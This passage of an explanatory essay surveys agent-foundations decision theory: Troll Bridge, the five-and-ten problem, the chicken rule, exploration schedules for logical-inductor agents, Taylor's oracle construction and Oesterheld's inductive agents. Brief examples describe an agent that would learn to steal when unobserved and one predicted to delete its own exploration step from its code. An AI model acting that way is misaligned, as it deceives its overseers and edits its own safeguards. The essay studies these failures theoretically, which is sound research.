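Several commenters thought that the agent's reasoning was sound. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up and the agent had better not cross. Demski finds this plausible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can never prove that the bridge is safe. He thinks it fails for the probabilistic agent, which could treat crossing as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is a bad idea.

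He uses chess to explain what he means by an independent reason. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that poor players would bungle the next three moves, so if she tried it she would lose the checkmate. In the discussion, Demski came to accept that an action that looks dumb can be evidence that your next actions will be dumb too. But he thinks it makes no sense to expect dumb moves to follow when that expectation is the reason the first move looks dumb.

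The most direct objection is that the agent treats implication as control. One commenter argued that the agent's conditional expectations are right for an outside observer who knows the code. If that observer sees the agent step onto the bridge, they should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to step onto the bridge, and its choice can't affect whether its logic is consistent, even though that consistency affects its choice. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he was pointing at. An EDT agent chooses as if it controlled the consistency of arithmetic, though it wouldn't claim to.

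Another commenter defended the agent by arguing that if you reason using Peano arithmetic and see a ball both stop and keep rolling, then Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. So in a sense its consistency depends on the ball, and the commenter saw no reason it shouldn't depend on the agent in the same way. Demski didn't find the idea absurd in itself, but he objected that the agent expects the bridge to blow up, in some sense, just because it expects the bridge to blow up, and that agents who think like this do badly.

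The objection about control seems to diagnose the problem correctly, but it weakens the bounded-reasoner reply. Premise 5 says that practical agents need no theory of logical counterfactuals, but we need at least part of such a theory to tell the agent which implications it may use and which it must ignore when it evaluates an action.

### Does limited compute help with the troll?

Steps 2 and 6 assume that the agent knows everything that follows from its logic, which a bounded reasoner doesn't. One commenter argued that a logically uncertain agent, confident but not certain of its own consistency, would cross because its expected utility would be above zero. Demski answered that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of the conclusion once it finds the argument from Löb's theorem. On his account, the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and to find this one eventually.

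A later commenter argued that if "provable" means provable in principle, step 2 fails because a bounded agent may never see the proof. If it means provable by the agent's own limited search, the commenter added, the search can prove only finitely many things, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replied that the bounded version can still apply, but only with extra assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

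Someone suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski saw two difficulties with this. An agent needs some time to think before its estimates are any good, and the proof is short, so the agent may find it before then. Working out when more thinking would do harm is also an unsolved problem itself, so an agent that could do it would have something more than conditional expectations.

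Demski claims, without giving the derivation, that an agent using a logical inductor and occasionally crossing at random also fails. It might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then one day find the proof and never choose to cross again. *passing troll bridge* also says this probably happens with inductors whose probabilities jump to 100% as soon as they prove something, and suggests it can happen with the standard kind. But the post describes an agent that seems to keep crossing when the cap on bets is in place.

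This works by giving a large starting budget to a trader that buys contracts on the bridge being safe. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5, and the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses at random. The trader starts buying when the price of a safe crossing, given that the agent crosses, drops below 51 cents, and would spend its whole budget by the time the price reached 50.5 cents. Since the agent crosses, these contracts come due and almost all of them pay $1, so whoever bets against the trader tends to lose money. Garrabrant's wealthy trader also survives, but because nobody can collect on its bets.

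The cap defeats the argument from Löb's theorem at step 2. Even if a proof appeared that crossing is disastrous, the other traders couldn't bet enough on it to change the price, and the agent would cross anyway. So a proof of Q no longer makes Q true. The post doesn't fully prove the result. It relies on a conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and on the assumption that news about explosions doesn't arrive systematically sooner than news about safe crossings. Its author calls the construction "horribly hacky".

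In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that reasoning a little loosely can block the proof, but he is uncomfortable with it. By ordinary standards, an agent that respects proofs more closely reasons better, yet here it would make a much worse decision. A bounded agent would therefore lose this protection if somebody improved its reasoning.

Demski's own approach is to have the agent learn conditional expectations from what happens, even if they disagree with what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would then keep expecting 10. He admits that this is a sacrifice, since the agent could expect something that its own logic contradicts. A commenter worried that an agent able to ignore a proof here might ignore good evidence elsewhere. Demski replied that any solution seems to need something like this,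 because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will fall for the troll.

Demski says that Troll Bridge may be too hard, that he isn't very concerned about it as a practical danger, and that he uses such examples to test theories of counterfactuals. His lack of practical concern is reasonable, since an ordinary choice between two bills doesn't involve someone who sets off an explosion when an agent follows its own safety rule. But the chicken rule was meant to prevent spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. Those proofs return if the agent drops the rule, and the argument above still applies if it doesn't. He suggests that rejecting the proofs in some other way might take a full account of logical counterfactuals.

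### Defined, accurate, correctable

All four of these estimates are defined. They differ in how they fail to be accurate, and in whether experience would help.

| Estimate | Accurate? | Correctable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 for the $10, mostly from malfunctions | Only as a forecast for agents that take the $10, most of which are broken | No, unless the agent can tell malfunctions from ordinary choices |
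| $5 for the $10, from a small error in J | No | Yes, if the agent sometimes takes the $10 |
| 0 for the $10, from the wealthy trader | No | No, because the agent never takes the $10 |
| −10 for crossing, from the proof | Only if the agent's logic is inconsistent | No, because the agent trusts the proof over its record of safe crossings |

With malfunctions, experience makes the estimate worse. While the agent still sometimes chooses the $10 bill without malfunctioning, its average winnings from that bill are $2.50. Once it acts on this figure and stops choosing the bill, it takes the bill only when it malfunctions, and the average falls to zero.

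The error in J is the easiest to repair. Demski expects an agent's conditional beliefs about very unlikely actions to be bad because it has so little experience of them, and this agent would learn what the $10 bill is worth by choosing it once in the ordinary way. If it really does take the $10 with probability 0.002, that will take 500 rounds on average. But if the 0.002 only measures its uncertainty about a deterministic program that always takes the $5, it will never choose the $10 and never learn.

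## Does making the agent try every action solve the problem?

A designer can ensure the agent learns what the $10 is worth by making it occasionally take the $10, whatever it expects to get. Under epsilon exploration, the agent takes each action with a small frequency ε, say on 1% of days, and otherwise takes the action with the higher conditional expectation. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it won't take an action, or becomes nearly sure that it won't, takes that action.

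Either rule keeps the agent unsure of its choice, so premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply holds. Whether premise 4 also holds depends on what the agent learns from its forced trials and what it loses by making them.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov worked out the chicken rule, and Slepnev published a proof of what it does in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle, so it can find out, without searching forever, whether a formal system S proves a given sentence. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent takes that action, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Otherwise, for each action, the agent looks for a payoff that S proves would follow, and it takes the action with the highest payoff.

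Slepnev applied this argument to a different puzzle, but it also works for the two bills. Suppose S proved the spurious sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". From the code of U, S also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". Both can hold only if A doesn't return 10, so S proves that A doesn't return 10. But then the rule makes A return 10, so S has proved something false. Therefore, if S proves only truths, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10. The rule is also never triggered, so the agent never has to take an action it thinks is worse.

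Limited compute weakens this protection. In his exchange with Gurkenglas, Garrabrant pointed out that the rule was designed for reasoners that have already proved every consequence of what they have proved. A reasoner that finds proofs in a haphazard order might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". Only a proof of the second sentence triggers the rule, so the agent can still use the first to complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

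An agent that works with probabilities uses a threshold instead of a proof, as the maximizer with forced tries does. It takes an action whenever its probability of taking that action falls below ε. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this as a way to implement epsilon exploration. A wealthy trader could try to block the forced action by holding the price of "the agent takes the $10" just above ε. But it would have to keep buying shares that pay nothing, losing at least ε on each, and every other trader could profit by selling to it. With a fixed ε these losses grow without limit, so the price eventually falls below ε and the agent takes the $10.

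### Trials that the agent can't foresee

Suppose the agent takes the $10 on every hundredth day and the $5 on the rest. A logical inductor soon learns the pattern, so it predicts that the agent will take the $5 on day 250. The results from days 100 and 200 need not affect its estimate of what taking the $10 on day 250 would yield. A trader can keep that estimate low without ever losing a bet by skipping the days divisible by 100.

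So the agent mustn't be able to tell whether it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant add that forced trials may give an agent its only data about some actions, and that an agent that can treat the times when it isn't exploring as a separate case could ignore those data.

Meeting this requirement can mean ignoring information about the world. In *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, the agent receives an observation from which it can infer whether it will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can still condition on every action and does reasonably well, but it loses anything else it could have learned from the observation. An agent that uses the observation finds that some actions have probability zero, so it again has to divide by zero to condition on them.

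The wealthy trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the $10, so uncertainty about the action is no substitute for taking it. In the earlier example, the market gave the agent a 4% chance of taking the $10, and the trader would have lost $50 if it did. If the agent takes the $10 on 4% of days, a fortune of $1,000 lasts about 500 days. If the 4% reflects only doubt about a program that always takes the $5, the trader never loses anything. The prices on any one morning could be the same in both cases.

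In the discussion after Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do*, David Manheim compared this to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The robot has never crossed the street, so it doesn't know whether it would get hit, and it stays where it is even when there are no cars.

### What the trials achieve

Garrabrant states that, with exploration, the logical-inductor agent takes the $10 on all but about an ε share of days. More exactly, the lower density of the days on which it takes the $5 is at most ε. As with the contrarian, the share of such days can rise above ε for long stretches, but it keeps falling back to ε or arbitrarily close to it.

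This is better than taking the $5 forever. With ε at 1%, exploration costs about 5 cents a day. It also limits how much small errors can grow. If the agent assigns taking the $10 a probability of at least 0.01, dividing by that probability multiplies an error in the joint term J by at most 100.

### Letting exploration thin out

Losing five cents a day is minor, but an agent that explores at a fixed rate never gets closer to acting optimally, and its mistakes could be worse in other problems. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a post explaining an idea of Garrabrant's, describes how an agent could explore less and less often and still correct its estimates.

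The exploration rate has to go to zero so that the agent loses almost nothing to exploration in the long run. But the expected number of trials has to be infinite, or a rich trader could afford to bet against a good action forever. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the expected number of trials is only 1, and the trader can avoid going broke. A rate of 1/n also goes to zero, but the expected number of trials is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

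With a trial rate of 1/n, a trader could still misprice the $10 only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of trials on those days is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the trader could survive. The agent could then choose badly on every one of those days, and they might be the days that matter most.

The solution is to explore enough on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. Give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On day n, the agent explores with probability

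εₙ = Σ p(X) / k, summing over the sets X that contain n, where n is the k-th day in X.

Suppose there are only two sets, all days and the powers of two from 2 upwards, each with weight 1/2. On day 1,023 the agent explores with probability about 0.05%. On day 1,024, the tenth power of two, the probability is about 5%. The expected number of trials on powers of two is at least half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. In the full scheme, no efficient trader can find a set of days on which it is safe from trials, and εₙ still goes to zero.

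*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) describes a gap in the obvious proof that these trials keep happening. The agent's exploration is pseudorandom, so the proof has to rule out that it explores a few times and then stops. The obvious argument is that if it did stop, a trader could sell a share in "the agent explores today" for about 1/n dollars on each day n, almost never pay out, and make unlimited money, which a logical inductor doesn't allow.

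But the trader may have to wait a long time to find out whether the agent explored. If it sells every day without waiting, the amount it might owe grows without limit, so its winnings don't count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may sell too rarely. For example, if the result for day n arrived only on day 2ⁿ, a trader that first sold on day 10 would earn about 10 cents in total.

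The author later added an update saying this isn't really an issue. The proof works if the days in question include an easily computed subset on which each result arrives before the next day in the subset. The agent's schedule also covers that subset, with a rate of at least p(X)/k on the subset's k-th day, so a trader that sells only on those days can still earn an unlimited amount.

### Trials that the agent can't undo

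Thinning assumes that the effects of each action are short-lived. If an action would destroy everything of value forever, the agent must never take it, which contradicts the requirement that it try every action infinitely often.

The conflict is exact if the trials are independent. Suppose the agent takes a ruinous action with probability 1/n on each day from day 2. The chance that it still hasn't taken it by day N is

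1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

which goes to zero. At a rate of 1/2ⁿ from day 1, the agent has about a 29% chance of never taking the action. But at that rate a rich trader can also keep a good action looking bad forever. In general, the agent has a chance of escaping ruin only if its exploration rates add up to a finite number, and then it has no guarantee of learning.

*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about a paper written with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, makes a broader claim. If an agent explores enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit, it explores enough to kill itself, as long as its environment is at least minimally difficult and dangerous. The post's author thinks agents shouldn't explore and that a person or another trusted entity should do it for them.

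*Musings on Exploration* (2018) gives examples of actions that nobody should try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground. It predicts that an agent with an exploration step would eventually remove that step from its own code. The agent would then explore only when it expected the information to be worth it and didn't expect a disaster. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited compute, explores for the value of the information. Garrabrant's agent can't explore this way because it considers only today's payoff, so it wouldn't count a ruined future against an action.

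A commenter replied that a logical-inductor agent learns mostly from trials in the lives of similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ choosing between the two bills and see the result of each choice. Exploration could then help in a choice the agent faces only once, though it would still lead a few agents to disaster. The post's author answered that the standard agent explores infinitely often anyway, so learning from simpler agents wouldn't make it explore less.

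Garrabrant made a related suggestion to Gurkenglas. Suppose an agent has a source of randomness and can simulate worlds where the randomness turned out differently. It could then have a probability of 1 − ε of never exploring, and learn from the simulated worlds where it does explore. But this assumes that the environment isn't learning from those worlds too. If it is, it might punish the agent in this world for what it did in another, and the agent couldn't find the best action just by comparing worlds.

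### Explored actions and chosen actions

An agent that explores can take an action either because it looks best or because a trial is due. Garrabrant notes that the same action could have very different consequences in the two cases, especially if somebody is trying to predict the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an interview for a job as a security guard. Everyone in your world explores occasionally, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read your source code. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. Stealing might work out very well as a random trial, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But if you learned from this that stealing works and made it your policy, the interviewer would see that you were untrustworthy.

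The same difficulty arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a logical-inductor agent starts out cooperating with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so these give the agent a better result, and it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent treats the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own.

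Garrabrant's clearest example changes the payoffs of the five-and-ten problem. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor with exactly the same beliefs as the agent expects it to take the $5. In a version with invented numbers, the agent receives the value of its bill plus 100r dollars, where r is the market's price for "the agent takes the $5 today". With trials on 1% of days, the payoffs are as follows.

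| The agent's habit | r | Payoff for taking the $5 | Payoff for taking the $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the $5, except in trials | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10, except in trials | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever the agent's habit, taking the $10 pays $5 more that day. An agent that usually takes the $5 earns $104 on most days and $109 when it tries the $10, so it starts taking the $10. As it does so, r falls, and it ends up earning $11 on most days. It now earns $6 when it tries the $5, so it has no reason to go back. Its estimates are accurate throughout, but they describe what happens when it departs from its habit without warning. Its trials don't show what it would earn if the predictor expected it to take the $5.

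This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it predicts that you will leave a smaller sum behind. EDT usually recommends leaving the smaller sum, because doing so is evidence that the large sum is there. But here r is a price in the agent's own market, so the agent can look up the prediction before it chooses, and its choice gives it no new evidence. A causal decision theorist would say that taking the $10 is right on any given day. But an agent that could choose its habit would choose the habit of taking the $5.

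A much more powerful predictor would remove this difficulty because it could foresee the trials. Trying the $5 would then bring $105 and trying the $10 would bring only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5. Garrabrant shows that the difficulty returns if the agent knows something that the predictor doesn't.

Suppose the agent sees a fair coin toss and the predictor doesn't. On heads, the agent gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects it to take the $5 on tails. On tails, the agent gains nothing by taking the $5, and on heads it can't change what it would have done on tails. It therefore takes the $10 either way and averages $10. An agent that took the $5 on tails would average (5 + 110) / 2 = $57.50. Trials don't help because the agent runs them after seeing the coin.

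One response is to let the agent find out what happens when it takes an action predictably. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes making the choice with an inductor that has run for less time. That inductor can't foresee the trials, but other agents that think for longer can. However, the agent then ignores everything it has worked out since. The post therefore suggests having the early inductor choose only a policy, a rule for responding to whatever the later inductor concludes. It calls this solution hackish and leaves open how early the first stage should be. If the later inductor chooses between actions, it may already know that no trial is coming, and the division by zero returns.

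### Transparent boxes

In another version of Newcomb's problem, which Demski describes in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, exploration gives the agent no data about one of its options. A small glass box contains $100, and a large glass box contains either $1,000 or nothing. Omega, a perfect predictor, first simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also finds both boxes full. If the simulated agent takes both, the real agent finds the large box empty.

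Suppose the agent explores pseudorandomly, so Omega's simulation reproduces its trials. If the agent would take both full boxes as a trial, Omega foresees this and leaves the large box empty. The real agent therefore never takes two full boxes, and the probability its inductor assigns to taking both, given that both are full, goes to zero however often the agent explores.

Its estimate of what it would get by taking both can then be anything, and its behaviour depends on which trader in its inductor started out rich:

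- If a wealthy trader bets that taking two full boxes would be catastrophic, the agent decides to take only the large box. With trials on 1% of days, it averages about $991.
- If a wealthy trader bets that taking two full boxes would be wonderful, the agent decides to take both. It finds the large box full only on the days when a trial would make it take that box alone, and averages about $109.

Neither trader loses money, because the condition of its bet never comes true. On an ordinary day the second agent would take both boxes if it saw that they were full, yet it is nearly certain that whenever it sees two full boxes it takes only one. This belief is true, because the agent sees two full boxes only when a trial is about to make it take one.

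The chicken rule does no better. An agent that sees two full boxes is nearly sure it will take only the large one, so the rule makes it take both. Omega foresees this and leaves the large box empty, which costs the agent $900. Demski had expected this kind of agent to take both boxes, but he calls the chicken rule "a really weird reason" to do so.

Omega can do all this with a copy of the agent's program and a faster computer. The agent could prevent this by using a hardware source of true randomness, which Omega couldn't simulate. But then the agent would sometimes take both full boxes as a trial and get $1,100. It would learn that taking both pays better, start doing so regularly, and find the large box empty from then on. So the agent learns nothing about taking both boxes if Omega can foresee the trials, and otherwise it wrongly learns that taking both is better.

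Parfit's hitchhiker is similar. A driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. *Stuck Exploration* describes a repeated version in which the agent must learn from experience. If the driver predicts perfectly, an agent that has reached town can't try not paying, because the driver would have foreseen it and left the agent in the desert.

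Demski thought the agent could get the missing data another way, by calculating what it would do if it saw two full boxes and observing that the large box is empty on the days when it would take both. But he hadn't managed to turn this into a working algorithm, and he later added a note saying he no longer endorses the direction the post argues for, although he stands by most of its observations.

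### Is exploration just a makeshift?

People who use exploration often dislike it. After Garrabrant's talk, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful that an agent needs such an odd rule to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant said it was, but he still thought exploration was the best available way to deal with spurious counterfactuals, because an agent that never tries something doesn't get good beliefs about what trying it is like.

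A commenter on the talk observed that people predict the consequences of many actions without ever taking them. We can do this because we assume the world has much more structure than logic guarantees. Logically, the universe could be set up to reward you for diving into a sewer, and you would never find out. Another commenter pointed out that a human who has to choose between $5 and $10 already has a lot of experience of the world. If the choice were the first thing that ever happened to you, it wouldn't be surprising if you needed to check.

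These comments suggest that an agent needs evidence, but might not have to get it by trying the same action in the same situation. Someone who has spent a few $10 bills knows what they are worth. The wealthy trader's hypothesis, that the $10 bill is worth $10 except when this agent takes it in this situation, is more complicated than the same hypothesis without the exception. An agent that gave much less weight to complicated hypotheses would usually reject it without trying the action.

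*Musings on Exploration* makes a similar argument about traps. To keep an agent away from a harmless action, a hypothesis has to fit all the agent's other evidence and add an extra law of nature that applies only to that action. The post predicts that this will rarely be a problem in practice. An agent could learn that a nuclear arsenal is dangerous from small tests in uninhabited places, and it could defer to a human early on, when it knows little.

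The preference for simple hypotheses doesn't guarantee success, however. How simple a hypothesis is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and Jan Leike and Hutter found that a bad choice of language can ruin AIXI. In their example, the language leads AIXI to believe that it will very likely go to hell if it departs from a particular sequence of actions. AIXI then follows that sequence forever and never finds out whether the belief is true.

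## Which agents can be proved to take the ten dollars?

Forced trials get a logical-inductor agent to take the $10 on nearly every day, but only by making it take actions it expects to be worse. A few other designs have a proof that the agent takes the $10, or at least a precise proposal for how it might. Taylor's 2018 variant of EDT needs no trials.

### An oracle that compares the two bills

Taylor considers a finite set of programs that can toss coins, always halt, and output 0 or 1. One of them is the universe, whose output is the agent's utility: 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5. The programs can consult a conditional oracle, a device that says which of two conditional probabilities is larger. The agent asks it whether

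P(U = 1 | A = 10) > P(U = 1 | A = 5),

and takes the $10 if the oracle answers yes.

What the agent does depends on the oracle's answer, and the right answer depends on what the agent does. Taylor handles this circularity by making the oracle random. Let Q be a probability distribution over all possible oracles, where an oracle is a way of answering every question. We want oracles drawn from Q to answer correctly about programs that consult an oracle drawn from Q. If one of the two conditional probabilities is larger, the oracle must identify it. If they are equal, it can answer either way. If one of the conditions has probability zero, any answer counts as correct.

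Because of that last clause, the five-and-ten problem returns. If Q always answers "no", the agent always takes the $5. A = 10 then has probability zero, so "no" is an acceptable answer.

Taylor rules this out with a condition about limits. She calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. The agent then has some chance of taking each bill, because some oracles answer yes and others answer no. Her condition is that Q must be the limit of a sequence of fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … such that the correct answers about those distributions also converge to Q. (She also allows weighted averages of such limits, which she needs in order to prove that a suitable Q exists.)

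The distribution that always answers no fails this test. Let Qₙ answer no with probability 1 − 1/n. The agent then takes the $10 with probability 1/n, and whenever it does, U is 1. The correct answer about Qₙ is therefore yes for every n, so the correct answers converge to yes and not to no. The general proof is the same argument for an arbitrary sequence:

1. Take any Q that meets the condition, with a sequence of fully mixed distributions that converges to it.
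2. Under each Qₙ the agent takes each bill with positive probability, so both conditional probabilities exist.
3. The universe program makes P(U = 1 | A = 10) exactly 1 and P(U = 1 | A = 5) exactly 0.
4. So the correct answer about every Qₙ is yes, with probability 1. The same is true of the limit, and of any average of such limits.
5. Q equals that limit or average. So the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the $10.

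Taylor also proves that for any finite set of programs, at least one Q meets the condition. She compares the condition to trembling-hand perfection, a refinement of equilibrium in game theory that requires strategies to still make sense if players make mistakes with a tiny probability. Her agent, however, takes the $10 with probability 1, so premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply is false of it. The nearby distributions supply the estimate that would otherwise be 0/0.

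### A correct model and a learned price

Taylor's agent and Garrabrant's both compare conditional expectations, and both can give the $10 a very small probability along the way, but only Garrabrant's can stay wrong, because the two agents get J, the joint probability of taking the $10 and getting utility 1, from different sources. In Taylor's construction, J is the probability that two actual programs produce those outputs. If P(A = 10) is 1/n, J is also exactly 1/n, so the ratio is 1 however large n becomes. In a logical inductor, J and P(A = 10) come from separate prices, so their ratio can be badly wrong even when both prices are nearly right.

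Taylor's theorem covers an agent that already has a correct model of what the universe does with each bill. A bounded reasoner can plausibly have that for a two-line program. Demski contrasts this with a choice about doors of a certain red, which might hide monsters that would destroy the universe. The agent can learn what is behind a door only by opening one, whatever theory of conditional probability it uses. Taylor's result shows that, unlike the door problem, five-and-ten can be solved by reasoning alone.

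### A threat with probability zero

Taylor's oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, so she splits a choice among three actions into two steps. One agent chooses between taking the first action and passing control to a second agent, which chooses between the remaining two. She proved that this method works in a five-ten-fifteen problem, but later added a comment describing a case where it fails.

The first agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 1/2 or 1. Both want the same thing, so the first should pass and the second should take 1. But Taylor found that her condition allows a solution in which the second agent always takes 1/2.

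Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers. In the nearby distributions, let the second agent choose 1 with a small probability δ. Both agents consult the same randomly drawn oracle, so their choices can be correlated. Suppose that 80% of the oracles that make the second agent choose 1 also make the first agent take the 0. Then

E[U | second agent chooses 1] = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

while choosing 1/2 brings about 0.5, because in those cases the first agent nearly always passes. The second agent therefore prefers 1/2. As δ shrinks to zero, the first agent's chance of taking the 0 also shrinks to zero, but the 80% stays where it is. In the limit the first agent always passes, and what stops the second from choosing 1 is a threat that the first agent never carries out.

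Taylor calls this a serious problem for sequential decisions and for games where all players share a payoff. As in the malfunction example, something else goes wrong on the rare occasions when the agent takes the better action.

### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld and colleagues instead give the agent no model of the world. In each round, their boundedly rational inductive agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never estimates rewards for the options it doesn't pick, and the theory doesn't define those rewards.

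The agent's competitors are hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option on each round and promise a reward for it. The theory asks for two things:

- **No overestimation.** The average amount by which the agent's estimates exceed its rewards must fall to zero or below in the long run.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis on some rounds and adds up the rewards minus the promises. This total is the hypothesis's record, and it must fall without limit over the rounds on which the agent turns the hypothesis down.

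Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and an agent that always estimates 1 never meets a hypothesis that promises more. The two requirements together settle the five-and-ten problem. If a reward of 1 stands for $20, the $5 is worth 0.25 and the $10 is worth 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 0.5.

1. Whenever the agent takes the $10, it gets 0.5. So this hypothesis has a record of exactly 0, however often the agent tests it.
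2. A record of 0 never falls without limit, so the agent can turn the hypothesis down on only finitely many rounds.
3. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5.
4. The agent doesn't overestimate, so its average reward must come to at least 0.5.
5. If it takes the $5 on a fraction f of rounds, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.25f. So f must go to zero.

A hypothesis here can make promises only about the option it recommends, so nothing corresponds to the wealthy trader's void bets. The agent can discredit a promise about the $10 only by taking the $10. If the agent kept taking the $5, it would face a hypothesis that keeps promising more and has never been discredited, which the coverage requirement forbids.

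The same argument applies to the adversarial offer, in which a₀ pays 1/2 and a₁ pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses a₀. The hypothesis that recommends a₀ and promises 1/2 always has a record of 0, so the agent's average reward must reach at least 1/2. Since a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take a₀ on all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Leaving out the rewards of untaken options makes a real difference to this problem. Theories of bandit algorithms usually measure regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned by always taking the best single option. Suppose an agent takes a₀ on a fraction p of rounds. It earns p/2 per round on average. Always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2, and a₁, if we count the 1 it "would have paid" on each round when the agent chose a₀, would have earned p. The regret is

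max(p, 1/2) − p/2,

which is smallest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. An agent that minimises regret therefore earns 1/4 per round, half of what it gets by always taking a₀. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a requirement partly because minimising it can mean minimising the money the agent actually gets.

The guarantee also covers options whose payoffs look random to every efficient program. The agent learns to earn at least the average payoff of such an option. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to leave the smaller sum, as EDT recommends. But two such agents playing each other can converge to nearly any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

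### What the guarantee costs

Like the theorems about logical inductors, these results hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent holds an auction among hypotheses on every round. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad history can eventually bid again. For example, the i-th hypothesis on the list could get 1/(n · i²) on round n.

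This can be extremely slow. Suppose that the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $5 and bids 0.25, and that the only hypothesis to recommend the $10 is the tenth. Its allowance is 1/(100n), so before it can outbid the first one it needs

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n > 25,

which takes about 40 billion rounds. A better list or a more generous schedule would shorten the wait, but the definition of the agent puts no bound on it.

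The agent also never stops testing hypotheses. In the same example, one hypothesis might always recommend the $5 and promise a reward of 1, perhaps on the assumption that the bill is a misprint worth $20. The agent can't keep estimating 1 when it earns 0.5, so the hypothesis's promise exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by only 0.75, so the agent must take the $5 infinitely many times, though on a smaller and smaller share of rounds. Every option that is always available has a hypothesis like this one. So unless the agent's estimates settle at the maximum reward, it must take every such option infinitely often, including any that would ruin it. Like Garrabrant's agent, it considers only the current round's reward.

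Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit can't run within that limit, although it can come as close as we like. But the proof that the agent takes the $10 doesn't use its uncertainty about its own action. It uses a rule about testing in place of premises 2 to 4, so it supports premise 5 but not the usual argument for it.

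### Conditional probability without the ratio

Other proposals keep conditional expectations but don't define them as ratios. Levi and Hájek prefer to treat conditional probability as basic, and Karl Popper gave axioms for this in which P(A | B) can have a value even when P(B) is zero. In 1994 Vann McGee showed that one can translate between Popper's conditional probabilities and ordinary ratios of probabilities that may be infinitely small. Taylor's limits look like a version of the same idea, because an action with probability zero gets its conditional expectation from distributions that give it a small positive probability.

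The value then depends on the choice of distributions. In the malfunction example, E[U | 10] is 10c / (m + c), where c is the probability of taking the $10 by ordinary choice and m is the probability of taking it by malfunction. As both probabilities shrink to zero, the limit is $10 if m is 1/n² and c is 1/n, $5 if the two are equal, and $0 if m is 1/n and c is 1/n². All three sequences of distributions satisfy the axioms, and an agent that is certain to take the $5 could have any of them. Taylor gets $10 because her universe contains no malfunctions, so every way of approaching the limit gives the same answer.

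### Demski's Dutch book

Demski gives a different reason to constrain an agent's estimates. Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations, meaning its views of what each action would bring, must agree with its conditional expectations, because otherwise a bookmaker can sell the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives related cases against causal decision theory, including a Dutch book with bets at different times.

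Demski's argument is easiest to follow with the malfunctioning agent. Its probability of taking the $10 is 0.002, and its expected payoff conditional on taking it is $2.50. Suppose its counterfactual expectation for taking the $10 is $10.

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a contract. If the agent takes the $10, the contract pays $10 minus whatever the agent ends up with. If it takes the $5, the contract pays nothing.
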